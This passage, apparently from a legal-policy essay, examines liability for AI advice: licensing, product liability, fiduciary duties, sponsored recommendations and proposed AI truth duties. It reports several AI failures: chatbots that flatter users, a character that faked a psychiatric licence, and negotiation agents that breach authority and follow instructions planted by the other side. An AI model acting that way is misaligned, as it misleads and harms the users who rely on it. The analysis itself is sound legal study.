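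The licensing claim doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way. Illinois courts define legal practice to include preparing court papers and giving "all advice to clients", and ChatGPT did produce court papers. OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT is not a person doesn't answer the claim, because the defendant is OpenAI. But Nippon relied on a statute from the 1800s about unlicensed persons and did not plead the 1917 law on corporations, which Kalish considers the obvious fit.

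Kalish also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, since it praises ChatGPT as an aid to justice while denying that it has any legal skill. The two positions are compatible for some products, such as a book of legal forms, which helps people who represent themselves but has no legal skill. They are harder to reconcile when a client can give the product a letter from her own lawyer and get back the conclusion that he is manipulating her.

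In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms from a user's answers, was practising law without a licence. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly states it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. The old licensing rule covered far more than legislators wanted, so they replaced the ban with a disclosure requirement.

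### Banning the pretence or banning the advice

State legislatures now face the same choice over chatbots. They can forbid a chatbot to pose as a professional, or forbid it to give advice that only a professional may give.

| Measure | What it forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, Business and Professions Code § 4999.9 | AI wording, in advertising or in use, that implies advice from a licensed health professional | In force since January 2026, with administrative enforcement |
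| Illinois, therapy statute of 2025 | Offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | In force since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York, bill S7263 | Substantive answers that would require a licence if a human gave them | Not passed; in the Senate Rules Committee since June 2026 |

California bans AI systems from posing as licensed professionals, while Illinois bans them from providing therapy, with exceptions such as self-help materials. New York's bill would ban chatbots from giving advice in law and several other professions, although its official summary describes it as a measure against chatbots "impersonating" professionals. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill reaches far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess when providing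 information becomes practicing a profession.

Only the ban on pretence is a truthfulness standard. If ChatGPT had told Dela Torre that it was not a lawyer but that her release looked binding, the answer would have been honest and correct, but S7263 would still have prohibited it. If a chatbot gives sound advice about sleep while claiming to be a psychiatrist, only the claim is false, and a ban on pretence covers it.

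Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character.AI is almost purely about pretence. The state sued in May 2026 under its Medical Practice Act over a user-created character called Emilie. According to the law firm Dechert, the state alleges that Emilie claimed seven years of psychiatric practice, offered to perform assessments and gave a false number when asked about a Pennsylvania licence. The character had more than 45,000 interactions with users. The state doesn't need to prove that any of Emilie's advice was bad, and officials can check a licence number in minutes.

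Winters wants to stretch the California statute further, arguing that ChatGPT implied it had a medical licence by giving him confident, personal diagnoses based on his records. But almost any useful answer about symptoms is confident and personal, so on his reading a ban on pretending to be licensed would also ban most useful medical advice. Section 4999.9 covers a "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed human is providing the care, and a confident tone is not a term, letter or phrase. The section also took effect more than five months after his injury.

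Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that S7263 would let users sue for actual damages, even if a notice said the chatbot was not human. The bill would cover companies that own, operate or deploy a chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the underlying model to someone else. Claimants would have to prove actual damage, but not carelessness or a false statement, so the bill would in practice work like liability without fault for harmful advice.

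In October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a narrower law, which bans a dozen "unsafe" features of companion chatbots, but only for users under 18 (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). In November she vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI systems to warn users about inaccuracy. She objected that it applied to every system regardless of context, even for artistic output that nobody takes as fact, and she had free-speech concerns (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Users lose little from the veto, since a blanket warning like ChatGPT's hardly helps them judge any particular answer.

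These laws complicate Dickinson's case for relying on old general rules. An Illinois statute from the 1800s could prohibit useful legal help altogether, while California's new AI statute prohibits only a specific lie.

### A mushroom guide or a pilot's chart

Product liability does not depend on client relationships or licences. The maker of a defective product is liable for the injuries the product causes, and in the strictest version the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. American courts have mostly refused to apply product liability to information.

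The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability law covers physical things, such as a book's paper and binding, but not the ideas in it. The court feared that liability without fault would make authors and publishers afraid to share ideas. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's contents.

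The same court had earlier treated charts for pilots as products. In one case, an airliner crashed on the approach to Las Vegas. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side in two drawings that looked alike but used very different scales. In *Winter* the judges explained that such a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was like a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

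A chatbot resembles both an encyclopedia and a pilot's chart. It answers in prose on every subject, but people use it to get a result and often act on that result without studying the reasoning. The court's worry about publishers also fits a chatbot developer badly. Putnam had not written the mushroom guide, and the injured readers could in principle have sued its authors for negligence. A chatbot's answer has no separate author, so if the law treats the developer as a mere publisher, injured users have nobody to sue.

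The better approach is to look at what the claimant says went wrong. A federal judge in Florida did this in May 2025, in a case against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app's design, but not over the ideas or expressions in it. ArentFox Schiff notes that Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her ruling.

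Under this approach, Winters can complain that warnings faded as conversations grew longer, or that OpenAI designed the chatbot to keep him engaged. He would have more trouble basing a claim on the sentence about his groin alone, because it looks like the error in the mushroom guide. A narrow tool such as a dosage calculator is closer to the pilot's chart, because it has one job and a correct answer for each input.

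For claims of bad design, strict liability would also be close to negligence in many states, because the claimant has to pass the same safer-design test that Volokh borrows for defamation cases.

### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company cannot exclude its liability by contract, including through its terms of use.

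The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. It would cover Winters's injury, but not Moffatt's fares, the borrower's late fee, Nippon's legal bills or damage to a reputation. National law still governs those losses and usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

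It is also uncertain whether a false answer is a defect. The directive's preamble states that information, such as the contents of e-books, is not a product. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours to treat rheumatic pain. The author had meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the paper it was printed on.

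A company could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is no different from the horseradish column. The counterargument is that the software's function is to produce answers, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction of the product itself. The counterargument seems stronger, since a newspaper with a wrong column still works as a newspaper. No court has yet had to choose between the two arguments.

### When the alternative is no advice

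The main objection to all these forms of liability is that most people who ask a chatbot about law or medicine would not otherwise consult a professional. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Tech Justice Law cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health questions. Two studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, though AI-detection software makes mistakes. If liability led developers to stop offering legal and medical answers, many of these users would have only a search engine.

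The leading cases don't fit well with the assumption behind the access argument, that AI advice fills a gap. Dela Torre's lawyer had given her the correct answer, and the chatbot's reply helped persuade her to fire him. Winters's relatives were telling him to see a doctor, though his earlier experience of doctors had been discouraging. In both cases the AI's advice displaced better advice, partly because it agreed with what the person already felt, and the access argument gives no reason to protect such sycophancy.

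The size of the benefit is also uncertain. ArentFox Schiff summarises a randomised study from the Oxford Internet Institute in which more than 1,200 people worked through medical scenarios. Chatbots given the full details by researchers identified the condition in 94% of cases. But people who used the chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with an ordinary search. The study tested models from 2024, and newer ones make fewer errors. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, announced in May 2026, reduced factual problems in health answers by 71%.

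Much of the failure came from users leaving out symptoms and chatbots not asking about them, so reducing factual errors would not fully solve the problem. A competent doctor asks about symptoms, and a court could reasonably expect a developer to make its chatbot do the same. This would improve the advice without withholding it. Access to advice does little good for someone with a blood clot if the advice keeps them at home. A separate evaluation at Mount Sinai, also in ArentFox Schiff's summary, found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies.

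The objection is stronger against some rules than others. It is very strong against S7263 and licensing claims like Nippon's, which would penalise good advice as well as bad. It is also strong against some of the court orders Winters seeks, such as hard-coded refusals to diagnose or suggest treatment. Dickinson warns that early regulation can push innovation into fields that are merely "more legally tolerable", and the unmet need is greatest in health and law.

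The objection about access has almost no force against a ban on posing as a doctor, since a false licence number doesn't give anyone access to anything. It is also weak against damages for specific failures, such as missing the signs of an emergency. People who can't afford a professional are usually the least able to absorb the losses from a bad answer, and without liability they would bear all of them.

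## Fiduciary duties of loyalty and candour

Advisers can be careful, qualified and accurate and still recommend whatever pays them best. Negligence and licensing law do little to prevent this, but fiduciary law does more because it requires some advisers to put the interests of the people they advise ahead of their own.

### What makes a relationship fiduciary

The philosopher Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, takes the usual conditions for a fiduciary relationship from legal scholarship. One party has discretion over matters central to another's welfare, and the other depends on that judgment without being able to check it. An employer has this kind of power over employees without being their fiduciary, so the stronger party must also have undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act in the other's interest, and the other must reasonably rely on that undertaking.

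The duties that follow demand different things:

- Loyalty means acting in the client's interests, and not putting one's own or a third party's first.
- Care means using competent judgment, which includes finding out what one needs to know.
- Candour means telling the client the important facts she needs to protect herself.

Suppose an investment adviser recommends an expensive fund. If she never looked at the fees, she has breached the duty of care. If she chose the fund because it pays her a commission, she has breached the duty of loyalty, and if she also kept quiet about the commission, she has breached the duty of candour. Candour goes further than the ordinary ban on misleading people because it requires her to volunteer that she is paid a commission.

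A car dealer has no fiduciary duties to her customers. She may recommend the car that earns her the most, as long as she describes it honestly, and she needn't mention that the dealer across the road sells a better one for less. Buyers know she wants to make a sale and allow for that when she praises a car.

The US Supreme Court explained in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963) why advisers are different. The firm behind an investment newsletter had bought shares, recommended them to subscribers as long-term investments, and sold its own at a profit soon afterwards. The justices held that a court could order the firm to disclose this practice without proof that it meant to harm subscribers or that subscribers had lost money. The firm may have believed its recommendations, but subscribers could not tell whether it made them for their benefit or its own.

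American investment advisers can keep many conflicts of interest if they disclose them fully and the client gives informed consent. If a similar rule applied to AI assistants, how well it protected users would depend on whether they understood what they were agreeing to.

### Information fiduciaries and their critics

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known proposal to extend fiduciary duties to technology companies. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he proposes treating many companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries". These companies encourage users to trust them but keep their operations secret, so users can't monitor what happens to their information. Balkin accepts that the duties may be narrower than a doctor's or lawyer's. *How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For* (2018) suggests that the duties might let companies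 show dog owners advertisements for dog food but forbid predatory promotions for payday loans.

Balkin was mainly concerned with how companies use personal data, not with whether they tell the truth. The two issues overlap in AI assistants, because someone who tells a chatbot about her debts gets advice shaped by what she confided.

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) attacked the proposal, using Facebook as its main example. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that a company whose only paying customers are advertisers has little reason to put users first, whatever the law calls it. They also argued that Facebook offers a communications network, not expert judgment, and that most users don't understand the terms they have supposedly accepted. They worried that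 the fiduciary label would distract legislators from the company's business model and market power.

The argument about shareholders is weaker than it looks, because directors have no duty to make money by breaking the law, and publicly listed asset managers already owe fiduciary duties to their clients. Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* defends Balkin's model against these critics. Even so, a company with divided incentives will tend to interpret its duty to users as narrowly as it can. According to the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary, and the idea is more useful as a model for legislation.

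Some of these objections don't apply to a subscription assistant. Its users pay, so the company has a reason to please them. It also gives individual answers to personal questions, which makes it much more like a lawyer than Facebook was. The point about consent still applies, since a subscriber knows the price but not what the developer rewarded in training.

Paying doesn't always remove the advertisers, either. ChatGPT's cheapest subscription, Go, carries advertisements, while the more expensive ones do not. In August 2026, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion in under 200 days, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week. That is still only about a dollar a year per user, and OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions and businesses, so it depends on advertisers far less than Facebook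 did.

A company that sells subscriptions also has a conflict of interest that Khan and Pozen didn't need to consider. It wants users to renew, and an assistant that tells people what they want to hear may keep them longer than one that corrects them.

### Lange on flattery

Lange's account centres on this sort of conflict. He thinks most work on aligning AI with human values looks at how an assistant behaves towards its user and neglects the developer, who controls its training, personality and memory. The developer can change any of these without the user seeing why, and people who return for months come to rely on the assistant. In his view, the developer's relationship with the user becomes fiduciary because the developer effectively undertakes to act for the user by designing an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for them. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't necessarily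 cancel that undertaking.

Lange treats flattery as two separate wrongs. A developer who shapes training to keep users engaged at the expense of their interests breaches the duty of loyalty, and the flattering answers themselves breach the duty of candour. The assistant has to be candid in the conversation itself. A warning at sign-up that it tends to agree with people isn't enough, because users forget it or assume that the present conversation is an exception.

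Flattery can come from training on human ratings as well as from a commercial motive. Lange first treats reliance on such imperfect ratings as a failure of care, which becomes disloyalty if the developer knows about the problem and leaves it alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. A court would then examine the developer's internal emails and test results instead of asking what the model "believed".

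A fiduciary can breach the duty of loyalty without causing harm. Lange compares the developer to a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits, and who is in breach even if the venture succeeds. Fiduciaries must eliminate a conflict of interest if they can, and otherwise neutralise it so it doesn't affect their judgment. If they can do neither, they must stop the activity. To neutralise the conflict, Lange suggests measures such as separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design training, and keeping records that outsiders can review. He doubts that this will be as easy as in finance, where an adviser's commission is distinct from her advice. In an assistant, engagement may be part of what the developer trained the model to produce.

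The argument for a fiduciary duty is weakest on whether anyone has undertaken to act in the user's interests. Shop assistants are also attentive, but that does not make them trustees. A court would more readily accept an express promise, and OpenAI came close to making one in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which tells users that answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". If that were untrue, a regulator could also challenge it as ordinary deception.

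Lange's fourth duty, good faith, makes it harder for developers to correct an assistant's flattery. He imagines a developer that retrains an assistant to push back more often, purely because it thinks this is better for users, and announces the change in advance. He considers this a breach because users never authorised the developer to impose its view of what is good for them. Yet loyalty and candour seem to require an assistant to disagree when the user is wrong. In principle, correcting false agreement differs from making an assistant contrary, because it gives users the honest judgment they already expected rather than imposing something new, but retraining a model will often do some of both.

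### Advertising inside assistants

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company labels the advertisements, keeps them apart from the answer, and matches them to the conversation and the user's past chats. Its rules for the original test excluded users under 18 and conversations near sensitive topics such as health and politics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system chooses the advertisements and another writes the replies.

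As of May 2026, Google was putting advertisements in its AI Overviews by default, while Anthropic had promised to keep its Claude chatbot free of them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

OpenAI tries to keep the adviser and the salesperson apart. In September it went further and began testing "Sponsored Agents", which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that users can talk to after clicking an advertisement. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends much the same division, with a general assistant that is free to show alternatives or tell a customer that nothing suits her, and a separate agent, with a clearly disclosed commercial role, for a merchant that wants to sell. This seems right, provided users notice when they move from one to the other.

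### A dishwasher with a referral fee

Suppose a user asks a general assistant for a quiet dishwasher under $800. Two models would suit her equally well, one at $600 and one at $750. The seller of the $750 model pays the assistant's operator $50 per sale, and the operator has instructed the assistant to favour that model. The assistant recommends it, truthfully describing it as quiet, reliable and well reviewed.

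A shop could lawfully give that answer about its own stock, but the answer is probably deceptive when it comes from an apparently independent assistant and the payment is hidden. The operator can fix most of that legal problem by adding a clear "Sponsored" label, though the user may still pay $150 more than she needed to.

One experiment suggests that the label may not help her much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book, after secretly designating a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books highly, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot that only listed those books first, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the figure rose to 61.2%. Adding labels and an advance warning reduced it to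 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Nearly all the influence came from what the chatbot wrote and little from position, which supports OpenAI's decision to keep advertisers out of the answer itself. But the experiment did not measure whether participants lost anything by it. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the others. The stakes were also tiny, since most participants would rather have had a dollar than the book they chose. Someone spending $750 might take a label more seriously.

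Disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions can reduce its influence more than disclosing only that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no real difference, unsurprisingly, since nearly everyone already knew. When the researchers also showed participants the chatbot's aim and its instructions, including one to conceal that aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, which is the same information the label gave.

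The operator might tell our user: "We earn $50 if you buy this one, and we have told the assistant to favour it." This disclosure would satisfy the duty of candour about the payment, and might halve the payment's influence if results from politics carry over to shopping. But the assistant would still not recommend the cheaper dishwasher. It would under a strict duty of loyalty, because the operator could not let the payment affect the choice at all.

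Disclosure works less well against subtler steering. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that favours questions about features on which the paying seller's product does well. Such an assistant might ask our user about noise and brand but never about price. It could then rank the products honestly on her answers and still pick the wrong one. A label on the product would not show her which question the assistant had left out.

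| What the operator does | With clear disclosure | Under a strict loyalty duty |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a labelled advertisement below an independent answer | Allowed | Allowed if payment really doesn't affect the answer |
| Lets a seller's payment influence the recommendation | Allowed | Forbidden, even if the product turns out to be the best one |
| Chooses its questions to favour a paying seller | Probably allowed, but hard to disclose usefully | Forbidden |
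| Hands the user over to a labelled sales agent | Allowed | Allowed, since the agent doesn't claim to act for her |

Users can do something to protect themselves from sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment in which an operator gently nudged 23 models to recommend a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price, and most did. Briefly asking for a comparison table stopped such recommendations in twelve models. But a user has to suspect a problem before she thinks to ask.

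Proving a breach from the answers alone would be difficult. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that chatbots can recommend different products when someone repeats the same question, so a single suspicious answer is weak evidence. An investigator would have to compare many answers given with and without the payment. A duty of loyalty makes proof easier in one respect, because the operator's instruction is itself the breach and a court can order the operator to produce it.

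### Testing agents that negotiate

An AI agent that negotiates a refund or sells a bicycle for a user has authority to commit her to a deal and has access to her confidential information. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests such agents against the duties that American agency law imposes on human representatives. Its 1,764 scenarios combine 252 situations with seven tactics the other side might use, such as false urgency or stonewalling. In each scenario, the agent is told the worst terms the user would accept and which decisions need her approval. Scripted software plays both the user and the other side, so every model faces the same conditions.

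In a typical failure, an agent was negotiating a credit on a user's internet bill. The company offered $140, and the user would accept no less than $145. The agent asked for $165 but revealed this minimum by adding that the user would complain to the authorities unless the company agreed "at or above $145". The company then offered $145.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models (ones anybody can download) on 1,435 of the scenarios and reserved the rest for development. An agent achieved "faithful success" if it got a deal within the user's limits, or walked away when no such deal existed, without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The models achieved this in 6% to 75% of scenarios. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92%, though Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built.

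| Duty | Failure that Liu measured | Range across the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Agreeing to terms worse than the user's limit | 1–26% of scenarios |
| Obedience | Making a deal or sharing a document without the required approval | 2–23% |
| Confidentiality | Telling the other side the user's limit | 2–80% |
| Candour (not in the main score) | Asking the user to approve an amount that nobody had offered | 0–27% |
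| Diligence (not in the main score) | Failing to escalate when an institution stonewalled | 25–93% of those scenarios |

Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach of the three main duties, from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. When the other side planted instructions in its messages, the models obeyed them in 5–57% of scenarios. Liu tested remedies on only one model. Adding a checklist of fiduciary duties to the prompt made no significant difference. Software that blocked unauthorised deals prevented nearly all of them, but did not stop the model from revealing secrets.

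Results like these would be most useful in a claim that a company took too little care. They could show that a failure was foreseeable and that other systems avoided it on the same task, which is the kind of evidence Walters lacked against OpenAI. They could also contradict an advertisement promising that an agent protects its user's interests. A company that had seen such results for its own model could hardly claim that it didn't know about the problem.

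A customer could not use the scores to show that an agent failed her. She would need the log of her own negotiation, though Liu's checks could be adapted to analyse it. The scores also do not describe the leading commercial systems. Liu tested models of up to 120 billion parameters, mostly with reasoning switched off, against an opponent that exploits secrets more aggressively than today's AI negotiators do.

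The test also measures little of loyalty in the legal sense, which concerns whose interests the agent serves. Suppose the internet company secretly paid the agent's operator, and the agent settled for $145 without trying for a better deal. The agent would still pass if the user had approved that figure and it had kept her limit secret, because Liu reports the quality of the deal separately. Evidence of the payment would have to come from the operator's records.

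### When the duty should begin

Lange's threshold is lower than it first appears. He thinks ordinary use of a general-purpose assistant creates fiduciary duties once someone has relied on it for months and given it personal information, and that these duties become more demanding as the person's dependence grows. This fits companion chatbots well. For other assistants, the length of the relationship is a poor guide to what is at stake, since a new user asking whether to cash in her pension needs loyalty more than a long-time user who wants recipes.

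Applying the full set of duties to all chat would be too demanding. It is not obvious what loyalty would mean when a user asks for a limerick, and a company with a legal duty to serve every user's best interests would have to keep deciding what those were. One part of loyalty could still apply to all chat, namely that an operator should not let a third party's payment influence an answer it presents as independent. An operator can follow that rule without deciding what is good for the user, and OpenAI already claims to follow it.

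Legislators could instead limit the duties to named fields such as health, law and money, where human advisers already have them. OpenAI's rules for keeping advertisements away from sensitive topics suggest that companies can sort conversations by topic, at least roughly. But a conversation can move into one of these fields partway through. Our user might begin by asking about dishwashers and end by asking whether she can afford one on credit, which is a request for financial advice.

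The argument for full loyalty is strongest when an AI agent acts for the user. Human agents owe loyalty in every field, because the person who appoints them gives up control and can't watch every step. Shoppers who use AI are increasingly in the same position. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. Liu cites company trials in which AI agents traded on employees' behalf, and the quality of the model affected the prices they got without the employees noticing.

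However, a duty that began only at the moment of purchase would be easy to avoid. The operator could have the agent recommend a dishwasher for its referral fee, then comply with the duty by buying it at the best available price. The duty also has to cover the advice that led to the purchase.

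## Proposals for a truth duty written for AI

Each existing rule requires more than a false answer, such as an adviser's relationship with a client, an advertisement or a damaged reputation. If a chatbot answers a student's question with the popular myth that people use 10% of their brains, she has no claim under any of these rules, because she has lost no money and nobody has been defamed.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes penalising false statements that an AI system should have recognised as likely to be false. Wachter and colleagues propose requiring companies that develop language models to take more care to make them truthful, whether or not anyone can identify a victim.

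### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues call a statement a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this at the time. The definition doesn't depend on why the system made the statement or whether the statement harmed anybody.

The proposed duty was deliberately written to require truth rather than honesty. Enforcing an honesty rule would require finding out what a model believes, and a developer could defeat the rule by building a model whose beliefs nobody can read. An honesty rule could also backfire: if training rewards a sales chatbot both for honesty and for telling a profitable falsehood, the chatbot can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

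Evaluators first estimate how likely a statement is to be true, using everything now known. They then ask whether an AI system could have detected the error with the information available when the statement was made. Evans and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that claims the hats it sells block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all similar chatbots would have described the hats more accurately or said they didn't know.

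Because the comparison is with other systems, a company gains nothing by using a weak model, and the standard rises as models improve. The comparison also avoids the need to establish what anyone at the company knew. In the Walters case, the question would have been whether comparable chatbots, given a link they couldn't open, would also have invented an embezzlement suit. If all of them would have, the standard would excuse them all. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could in that case build their own system to compare against, though this would be expensive.

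They want penalties to rise steeply with the seriousness of the falsehood. Evaluators could give each claim an accuracy score from 0 (clearly false) to 1 (clearly true) and add (1 − accuracy)^*a* to the system's total. If *a* is 1, two half-truths with a score of 0.5 count as much as one clearly false claim. If *a* is 3, each half-truth adds only 0.125, so eight of them count as much as one clearly false claim.

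The developer is responsible for a negligent falsehood if it built a system that doesn't reliably aim at the truth, and the deployer is responsible if its instructions caused the falsehood. Nobody is at fault if the system reasonably relied on an outside source that turned out to be wrong.

### Why AI might face a stricter rule than people

No general law punishes people for every careless falsehood, so Evans and colleagues have to explain why AI should be treated differently. One reason is that the threat of personal punishment, which can deter an employee from lying for a company, doesn't deter a model. Another is that a single model can tell personalised lies to millions of people.

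They also think a strict rule would be less burdensome to apply to AI than to people. Recording and checking everything a person says would be intolerable surveillance, while checking a chatbot's statements could be cheap and largely automatic. Enforcing the rule could even be cheaper than enforcing existing law, which often requires proof that a falsehood caused harm.

Their last reason is that people need some freedom to say false things, to protect their privacy and free speech, and AI systems have a weaker claim to that freedom. This is less convincing now that people use chatbots to draft their own court filings, because a rule about what a model may write also affects what its users can easily say.

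### Testing, adjudication and the risk of capture

Evans and colleagues describe two kinds of institution. Certifiers would test a system before its release, and adjudicators would rule on statements that someone challenged afterwards. Either could be public or private. Certification might be a voluntary label, a condition of entry to an app store or a legal requirement for a whole industry. A system that failed after release could lose its certificate or face penalties.

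Testers and adjudicators would each catch things the other misses. A model may behave differently with testers than with real users. Adjudicators see real conversations, but only the ones people complain about. Testing also needs large samples. If a system gives one negligent falsehood in every 1,000 answers, a test of 3,000 answers should find about three, but could easily find one or five by chance.

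No system will be right on every question, so Evans and colleagues suggest a more modest requirement for the worst case, that a system never lie to defend an earlier mistake. After an error, testers would ask follow-up questions and check that the system withdrew the claim when they showed it contrary evidence. The Hangzhou chatbot would have had a mixed result. It repeated its false claim when challenged but, according to the legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026), admitted the error once the user gave it information from the university's website.

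Evans and colleagues worry most that somebody would capture these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda. A governing party could appoint sympathetic adjudicators, whose rulings might then serve as precedents or train later automated judges. Honest adjudicators could also do damage. Evans and colleagues give the example of a public health agency that wants its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 is airborne. An adjudicator who followed the official consensus of the time might have penalised that statement.

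To reduce the risk, they would let AI systems express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. A chatbot could suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Adjudicators would base their rulings on evidence instead of precedent and keep revising those rulings. Several bodies could share the work, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia could do it. However, having more bodies also makes it more likely that someone will gain control of one.

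The caveat rule protects unpopular views well, but adjudicators still have the power to decide which statements need a caveat. Captured adjudicators could demand one on every statement about climate change.

Adjudicators also need to understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging. In 2021, Evans and colleagues could assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question. Where that is no longer true, adjudicators must either penalise claims they can't check, which deprives users of real knowledge, or accept them, which lets the system lie. The proposed solution is to have trusted AI systems help judge untrusted ones, but someone first has to establish which systems to trust.

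### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues are less concerned with flagrant falsehoods than with small errors that only an expert would notice. They define an answer to a factual question as careless speech if a reasonable user would take it as authoritative and it has at least one of several faults. It may contain wrong or invented facts, but a true answer can also be careless if it omits vital context, relies on one school of thought, shows no sign of uncertainty or lacks proper sources.

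Any single answer of this kind does little harm, but the damage builds up as people repeat the errors and developers train new models on text that contains them. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of it by looking up English words one at a time in a dictionary, which made Scots look like accented English. When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it produced similar text.

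The strongest argument for a new duty is that nobody could sue over cumulative harm, but the evidence for such harm is thin. Wachter and colleagues rely largely on analogies and on experiments in which image-processing systems got worse after training on machine-made images. They accept that a full account of the harm isn't yet possible.

In a 2024 survey of European law, Wachter and colleagues found duties of truthfulness for journalists, researchers and advertisers, but none that clearly applied to the makers of general-purpose models. The AI Act requires these companies to document their models, and to test the most powerful ones for serious risks, but not to make the output true. The Digital Services Act has duties on misinformation, but it is aimed at online services that host other people's content, and a chatbot creates its own. Wachter and colleagues see more promise in national laws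 on archives and libraries, since people increasingly use chatbots to look things up.

They found their best precedent in a German case about Google's autocomplete. When people searched for the chairman of a food supplement company, Google suggested adding "fraud" or "Scientology", though he had no connection with either. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour, holding that users expect such suggestions to mean something, even though an algorithm draws them from other people's searches. However, Google had to act only after a complaint, and the case was about one man's reputation.

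The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose goes much further. Providers of both general-purpose and specialised models would have to:

- take steps to align their models with the truth
- draw on diverse and representative sources
- report to public institutions and civil society on how they do this
- consult local people on especially contentious topics

They want the public to help fine-tune models and design their safeguards, so that no company or government alone decides what is true.

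A provider would break this duty through poor design or a poor process, not through one wrong answer. Wachter and colleagues leave open which body would enforce it, what the penalty would be and how much careless speech is too much. Until these questions are settled, a company could hold consultations and publish reports but change very little.

Public participation is also an odd way to settle facts. Wachter and colleagues criticise language models for presenting whatever people write most often as true, and a public panel could make the same mistake. Their proposal makes most sense if the public helps decide how a model should present a disagreement, while factual questions are decided on the evidence. Somebody would still have to decide which questions are open to disagreement.

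### A settled question and a disputed one

The student's question about the brain has a settled answer, which is that people use virtually all of it. When researchers tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, it repeated the myth that people use only 10%, probably because it had learned from people who repeat that myth. Whether minimum wages reduce employment is disputed, and Evans and colleagues use it as an example of a question on which reasonable people confidently disagree. The table applies both proposals to possible answers.

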